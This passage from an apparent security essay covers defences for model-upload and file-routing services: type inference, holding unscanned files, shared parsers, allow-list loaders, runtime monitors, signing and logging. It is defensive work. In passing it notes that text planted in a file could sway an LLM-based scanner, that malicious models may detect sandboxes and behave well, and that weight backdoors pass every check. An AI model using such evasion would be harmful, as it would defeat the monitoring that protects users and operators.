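Suppose labels are wrong on 5% of files from honest senders and the classifier is wrong on 1%. If the errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.05% of these files, a twentieth of the classifier's own error rate. The real benefit is probably smaller, because its author and the classifier may both mislabel an unusual file. A hostile sender can mislabel every file, so for those files the router depends entirely on the baseline and the classifier.

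The label matters more when the program that opens the file also relies on it. Koch and colleagues describe a demonstration in which a digitally signed file showed one payment as a PDF and a larger one when a changed extension made the computer open it as an image. In such cases the declared type helps determine the real type, so a router that discarded the label would lose useful information.

The rule has to apply inside each check as well as in the router, as in the advisory's suggested fix for how picklescan chooses a parser.

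Running more checks takes more computing time and produces more false alarms. A sender could also waste the service's resources by declaring a type whose checks need a lot of computation. This matters for a service with heavy traffic, but each item has only one declared type, so the extra work per item is limited.

The same rule suits tool descriptions, and some experimental evidence supports adding warnings to them. In *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) rewrote tool descriptions to warn the model about risky inputs and had the model review its own calls. Only 0.13% of attacks succeeded on a set of 792 malicious prompts. The method assumes an honest tool provider, so this result does not justify letting a reassuring description remove a check. The same team surveyed 1,856 tools from popular servers and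 found annotations on only 325 (18%). Because missing labels are so common, they must not remove checks either.

### Hold items that no check has cleared

Holding every item without a verdict keeps items from getting through because a scan crashed or was unsupported. In the eBay benchmark, this cut the share of malicious families that ModelScan let through from 69% to zero, but it also stopped 31% of the harmless ones. Two studies of real models suggest that on a public hub, the rule could hold many more harmless models for each malicious one it catches than it did in the benchmark.

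Qin and colleagues inspected the 685 popular pickle-based models that had no valid scan result on Hugging Face and found nothing malicious. Blocking these models would have stopped no attack and would have cut off access to harmless models, including one with 2.6 million downloads a month. Malware may be more common among less popular models, which the study did not cover.

In *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026) collected 88,789 model files from Hugging Face and monitored what each did to the computer as it loaded. They got no verdict on 10,815 of them (12%), because those models needed software the researchers had not installed. Of the 77,974 files with a verdict, 23 were malicious. If the rate was the same among the files without a verdict, holding all 10,815 would have stopped about three malicious files, along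 with roughly 3,400 harmless files for each.

At that ratio, a service that holds everything will have a long queue, and its staff may start approving files without looking. It is better to reduce the number of missing verdicts. In a smaller test of 334 models, the same researchers installed the missing software by hand and got a verdict on every file. A second scanner can also help, but only if it can clear the harmless files that the first one leaves undecided, which ModelAudit could not do in the eBay benchmark.

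A service can hold a file without blocking all access to it. The service could leave the file accessible to its owner, allow it to run only in isolation, or ask the uploader for a copy in a simpler format. The evidence that holding items blocks attacks is strong when a check reports its own failures, but there is much less evidence about which of these arrangements users would tolerate.

### Make the checker read what the consumer reads

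A hold doesn't help when a scanner finishes normally but has read something different from what the consumer will read. The most direct remedy is for both to use the same parser. DITTO, Qin and colleagues' scanner for pickle-based models, does this by letting the machine-learning library's own loader find the pickle data inside a model file. It intercepts the data before the library executes any of it, then works through the instructions without carrying out the dangerous ones.

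DITTO completed its analysis of all 1,051 models in the researchers' benchmark, while three other scanners completed between 79% and 99%. However, DITTO chooses the loader by file extension by default, so a wrong extension can still make it use the wrong loader. The user can name the loader instead, which Qin and colleagues consider reasonable because anyone who intends to use a model has to know how to load it. But a hub often won't know which loader its visitors will use.

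Another approach is to rebuild the item in a simple form and pass only the new copy to the consumer. Koch and colleagues wrote a tool, ImSan, that opens an image and saves only what is needed to display it. They tested it on 392 polyglot images and confirmed by inspection that it had removed the hidden content from every one, though this result is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1%. ImSan also deletes legitimate metadata. It has to open the untrusted file, which could exploit a flaw in the image software, so Koch and colleagues advise running it in isolation.

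For AI models, the equivalent is to convert pickle files to a format that stores only weights, such as safetensors. This works only if developers then delete the old file. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that developers often keep the pickle version beside the converted one, and that repositories with both had 1.7 billion downloads a month. Conversion also can't preserve a model that depends on custom code.

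Where neither approach is practical, a service can compare several parsers to find files that are open to more than one reading. Robinson (2020), in *Looking for Non-Compliant Documents Using Error Messages from Multiple Parsers*, ran 10,000 PDF files through 22 tools and recorded which of 955 types of error message each file produced. About 9,000 of the files were ordinary ones from the internet, and the rest came from a collection of dangerous files. Robinson then calculated

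λ(f) = L_dangerous(f) / L_ordinary(f),

where each L measures how well a file's pattern of errors fits one of the two collections. A high λ means that the file behaves more like the dangerous ones.

The method rated a randomly chosen invalid file as more suspicious than a randomly chosen valid one 95% of the time among ordinary files and 80% of the time among dangerous ones, so it was weaker on the files that mattered most. It also needs a sample of each kind of file to learn from, and it detects departures from the PDF standard, which are not necessarily attacks. One valid file in the collection produced seven error messages, so a service that rejected every file on which the parsers disagreed would reject some good ones. It would do better to treat disagreement as a reason for closer inspection.

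Robinson found that tools from different programmers were much more informative than one programmer's tool run with different settings. Different parsers can help show which files are ambiguous, but the check that decides whether a file is safe should still share a parser with the consumer, so that both read the file the same way.

### Restrict what the consumer can do

All of these measures can fail, so it helps to limit what a file can do when someone opens it. An allow-list loader permits only certain functions, whatever the file's label or scan result. PyTorch has one with a single fixed list. Kellas and colleagues' PickleBall makes a separate list for each library by analysing the library's source code to find the functions its models need. If a model refers to a function that is not on the list but never uses it, PickleBall continues loading the model.

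Kellas and colleagues compared these loaders with two scanners on 252 harmless and 84 malicious models.

| Tool | Harmless models stopped (of 252) | Malicious models missed (of 84) |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan (scanner) | 16 | 9 |
| ModelTracer (scanner) | 0 | 40 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | 95 | 0 |
| PickleBall | 51 | 0 |

PickleBall loaded 79.8% of the harmless models and refused every malicious one. PyTorch's loader also refused every malicious model but loaded only 62.3% of the harmless ones. PickleBall typically added less than 2% to loading time, and making a list took about 14 seconds per library.

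Individual libraries varied widely around the average. PickleBall loaded all 76 models from one popular text library but only 15 of 51 from YOLOv11, an image-recognition library. Some failures had mundane causes, such as a library using two names for the same function. Library maintainers could probably fix many of these if they published the lists themselves.

People may switch off a loader that rejects their models. In a sample of 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle models, Kellas and colleagues found that 15.4% had at least one model that PyTorch's restricted loader could not load. The text-analysis library flair disables that loader so that its models work. An allowlist that fits the models better reduces this risk, but PickleBall still rejects one harmless model in five.

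Restricted loaders can have flaws. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) describes one that let a model run commands despite PyTorch's restrictions. PyTorch 2.6.0 fixed the flaw. Kellas and colleagues warn that an attacker might be able to combine permitted functions in a harmful way, although they knew of no such attack.

When a model uses a function outside PyTorch's allow-list, DITTO asks a language model to judge how the function is used instead of rejecting the model automatically. DITTO caught all 92 malicious models in the benchmark and wrongly flagged an average of 0.7% of the 959 harmless ones, for an F1 score of 0.966. The best of the other scanners scored 0.776. DITTO was slower, at 4.2 seconds per model compared with about 0.2 seconds for the others.

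These results depend heavily on which language model makes the judgement. When Qin and colleagues substituted GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 malicious models, mostly simple demonstrations that did no real damage. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, it made no mistakes. An attacker might also put text in a file to influence the language model. DITTO resisted one such attempt, but Qin and colleagues describe that test as preliminary. DITTO's low rate of false alarms makes it attractive as a check, but it can't replace restrictions on the consumer, because nothing stops the code if DITTO's judgement is wrong.

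Another option is to restrict the model's access to the computer. MOAT, the monitor that Digregorio and colleagues designed and used on the Hugging Face files, has a list of the actions that a machine-learning library normally performs while loading or running a model. It flags anything else, such as an unexpected network connection, as suspicious. The list has only 27 distinct entries for three libraries, and the monitor works without information about the file's format. All 23 models it flagged on Hugging Face were malicious. The researchers did not inspect the tens of thousands it passed, so they don't know how many malicious models it missed.

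MOAT was also tested on most of the PickleBall dataset after 21 malicious models were relabelled as harmless, mainly because they only displayed a message. MOAT made no errors with the new labels but missed 21 of 80 malicious models with the old ones. Both counts are fair, but they measure different things, since MOAT looks for harm to the computer and PickleBall blocks any unexpected function.

MOAT records a suspicious action and leaves the operator to stop it, whereas a sandbox prevents the action. Either may fail if a malicious model detects that it is being watched and behaves well. Digregorio and colleagues say they know of no models that do this. However, *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) reports that most of the malicious code it found in model repositories showed signs of checking for virtual machines, which analysts often use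 as sandboxes. The two studies examined different material, and code that checks for a virtual machine doesn't always hide its behaviour, but the risk deserves more attention than MOAT's designers give it. The 2026 study also found about 45,000 repositories that run code during loading, and little or no sandboxing on most hubs.

### Sign the metadata

A digital signature proves who made a claim and that nobody has changed it since. This prevents someone from impersonating a publisher or replacing a label before it reaches the user. The signature doesn't prove the claim is true, because a publisher can sign a false label.

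The main standard for AI models comes from the Open Source Security Foundation. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a tool that can sign models of any format and size. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, the signed record lists each model file's path and hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's bytes. Because the path includes the file name, verification should fail if someone later changes a file's extension. A signature on the bytes alone, as in the PDF that could also open as an image, doesn't give this protection.

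A signature protects only what it covers. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that if a developer signs the weights but not the templates and settings that come with them, an attacker can change the unsigned parts. In that study, signing the whole package and verifying it before use stops the attack. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) concerns a related gap that arises when users run a compressed version of the model the developer signed.

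Verification is fairly fast. Dhekne (2026), in *Modelstamp*, measured 0.03 seconds for a 10-megabyte model and 3.3 seconds for a 1-gigabyte one. The tool compares a model with a record made when the model was saved, and Dhekne deliberately tested cases that it could not detect. For example, anyone with the shared secret key could forge a valid record, and a model that was already malicious when its record was made would pass every later comparison.

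The organisations that promote signing acknowledge such limits. Google (2023) wrote that signatures cannot answer every question a user has about a model. Sigstore's *Security model*, which describes a widely used signing service, states that the service does not guarantee protection against a compromised user identity. Google (2025) hopes to build on signatures to create tamper-proof metadata records that people and programs can read. These records would make it easier to trace a bad model after an incident, but they could still be wrong.

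There is less evidence that signing protects people in practice. NVIDIA has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. But a signature helps only if somebody checks it, and *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) notes that users still have to arrange the check themselves when they download a model.

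Signing labels helps assign responsibility, even though attackers can sign theirs too. A service that knows who signed a false label can review everything else from that publisher, and an MCP client can't follow the rule about trusted servers unless it knows whose server it is using. The router should still run the usual checks on signed items. If safety depends on a flag being true, something has to enforce it, as the MCP project's distinction between hints and contracts implies.

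### Report decision rates and log mismatches

An operator can't tell whether the other principles are working without knowing how often each check reaches a decision. For the 92 malicious models in Qin and colleagues' benchmark, ModelScan's published miss rate was 8.4%, but that rate counts only the models on which it reached a verdict. It cleared seven of those, and the figures imply that it reached no verdict on another nine. A default-permit pipeline would therefore admit 16 of the 92, or 17%, about twice the published miss rate.

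Default-deny would reduce the number of harmful models admitted to seven, but false alarms and missing verdicts together would stop about 246 of the 959 harmless models, or 26%. That is much higher than ModelScan's published false-alarm rate of 4.9%. ModelScan reached a verdict on 79% of models here and on half of the labelled families in the eBay benchmark, so an operator needs to measure the decision rate on the service's own traffic.

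The service should also log each item's declared type, inferred type, checks and results. The log would let investigators connect a wrong label with a skipped check, which they currently cannot do. Research datasets rarely show this connection, because their makers tend to remove mislabelled files. Koch and colleagues, for instance, discarded any file whose extension did not match its contents. The log wouldn't block anything, and there is no direct evidence that keeping one reduces harm.

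Many mismatches will be innocent, especially when several formats share an extension, so an alert for each one would soon become a nuisance. It would be more useful to look for patterns, such as a sudden increase in one kind of mismatch or several mismatches from a single account.

Publishing decision rates might help attackers find file types that a service can't analyse, though they can already test open-source scanners themselves. Under default-deny, using an unsupported type only gets their file held. The risk is much greater for a service that still lets such files through. That service could share the detailed figures privately with customers until it has fixed the problem.

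### An example: a model-upload service

A hypothetical service chooses scanners by file extension and accepts any file whose scan fails. It receives 100,000 files, including 100 malicious pickle files. Thirty of these have correct extensions and contain something the pickle scanner recognises. Another 30 contain something it would recognise but have misleading extensions. The scanner fails on 20, reads 10 differently from the program that will load them, and reads the last 10 correctly but doesn't recognise the danger. The numbers are invented, but researchers have found each of these kinds of failure in real systems.

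| Stage | Malicious files accepted | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Original service | 70 | The scanner catches only the 30 recognisable files with correct extensions |
| Infers the type | 46 | 27 of the 30 mislabelled files now reach the scanner, but three correctly labelled ones no longer do |
| Lets labels add checks | 43 | The three correctly labelled files reach the scanner again |
| Holds files without a verdict | 23 | The service holds the 20 files whose scans fail |
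| Uses the consumer's own loader to read files | 13 | The scanner now catches the ten files that it used to misread |

The table assumes that the classifier is wrong about one file in ten, so replacing labels with inferred types introduces a new failure, which the next step fixes. Holding files without a verdict has the largest side effect. If 12% of the harmless files get no verdict, as in the MOAT study, the service will hold about 12,000 of them. Using the consumer's loader may reduce that number, since some scans fail only because the scanner can't find the pickle data.

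Thirteen malicious files remain. Three have misleading extensions and the classifier also misidentified them, while the other ten contain dangers that the scanner doesn't detect. An allow-list loader could stop all 13 from running, but the service can enforce its use only on its own computers, for example when it generates a preview. Users load models on their own computers, where they may have switched the restrictions off.

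Signing doesn't catch any of the 13, because their authors can sign them. It does stop anyone from replacing a harmless model after the service has checked it, and it helps the service find an attacker's other uploads. The log may expose the three misrouted files if their declared and inferred types differ, although the service would have to notice them among many harmless mismatches.

The seven principles don't address some dangers. A model's weights can contain a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that appears only in response to a particular input. Lan and colleagues point out that scanners for unsafe code can't rule out backdoors. A model with one could have a correct label, load without running any unexpected code, and pass all of the service's checks.
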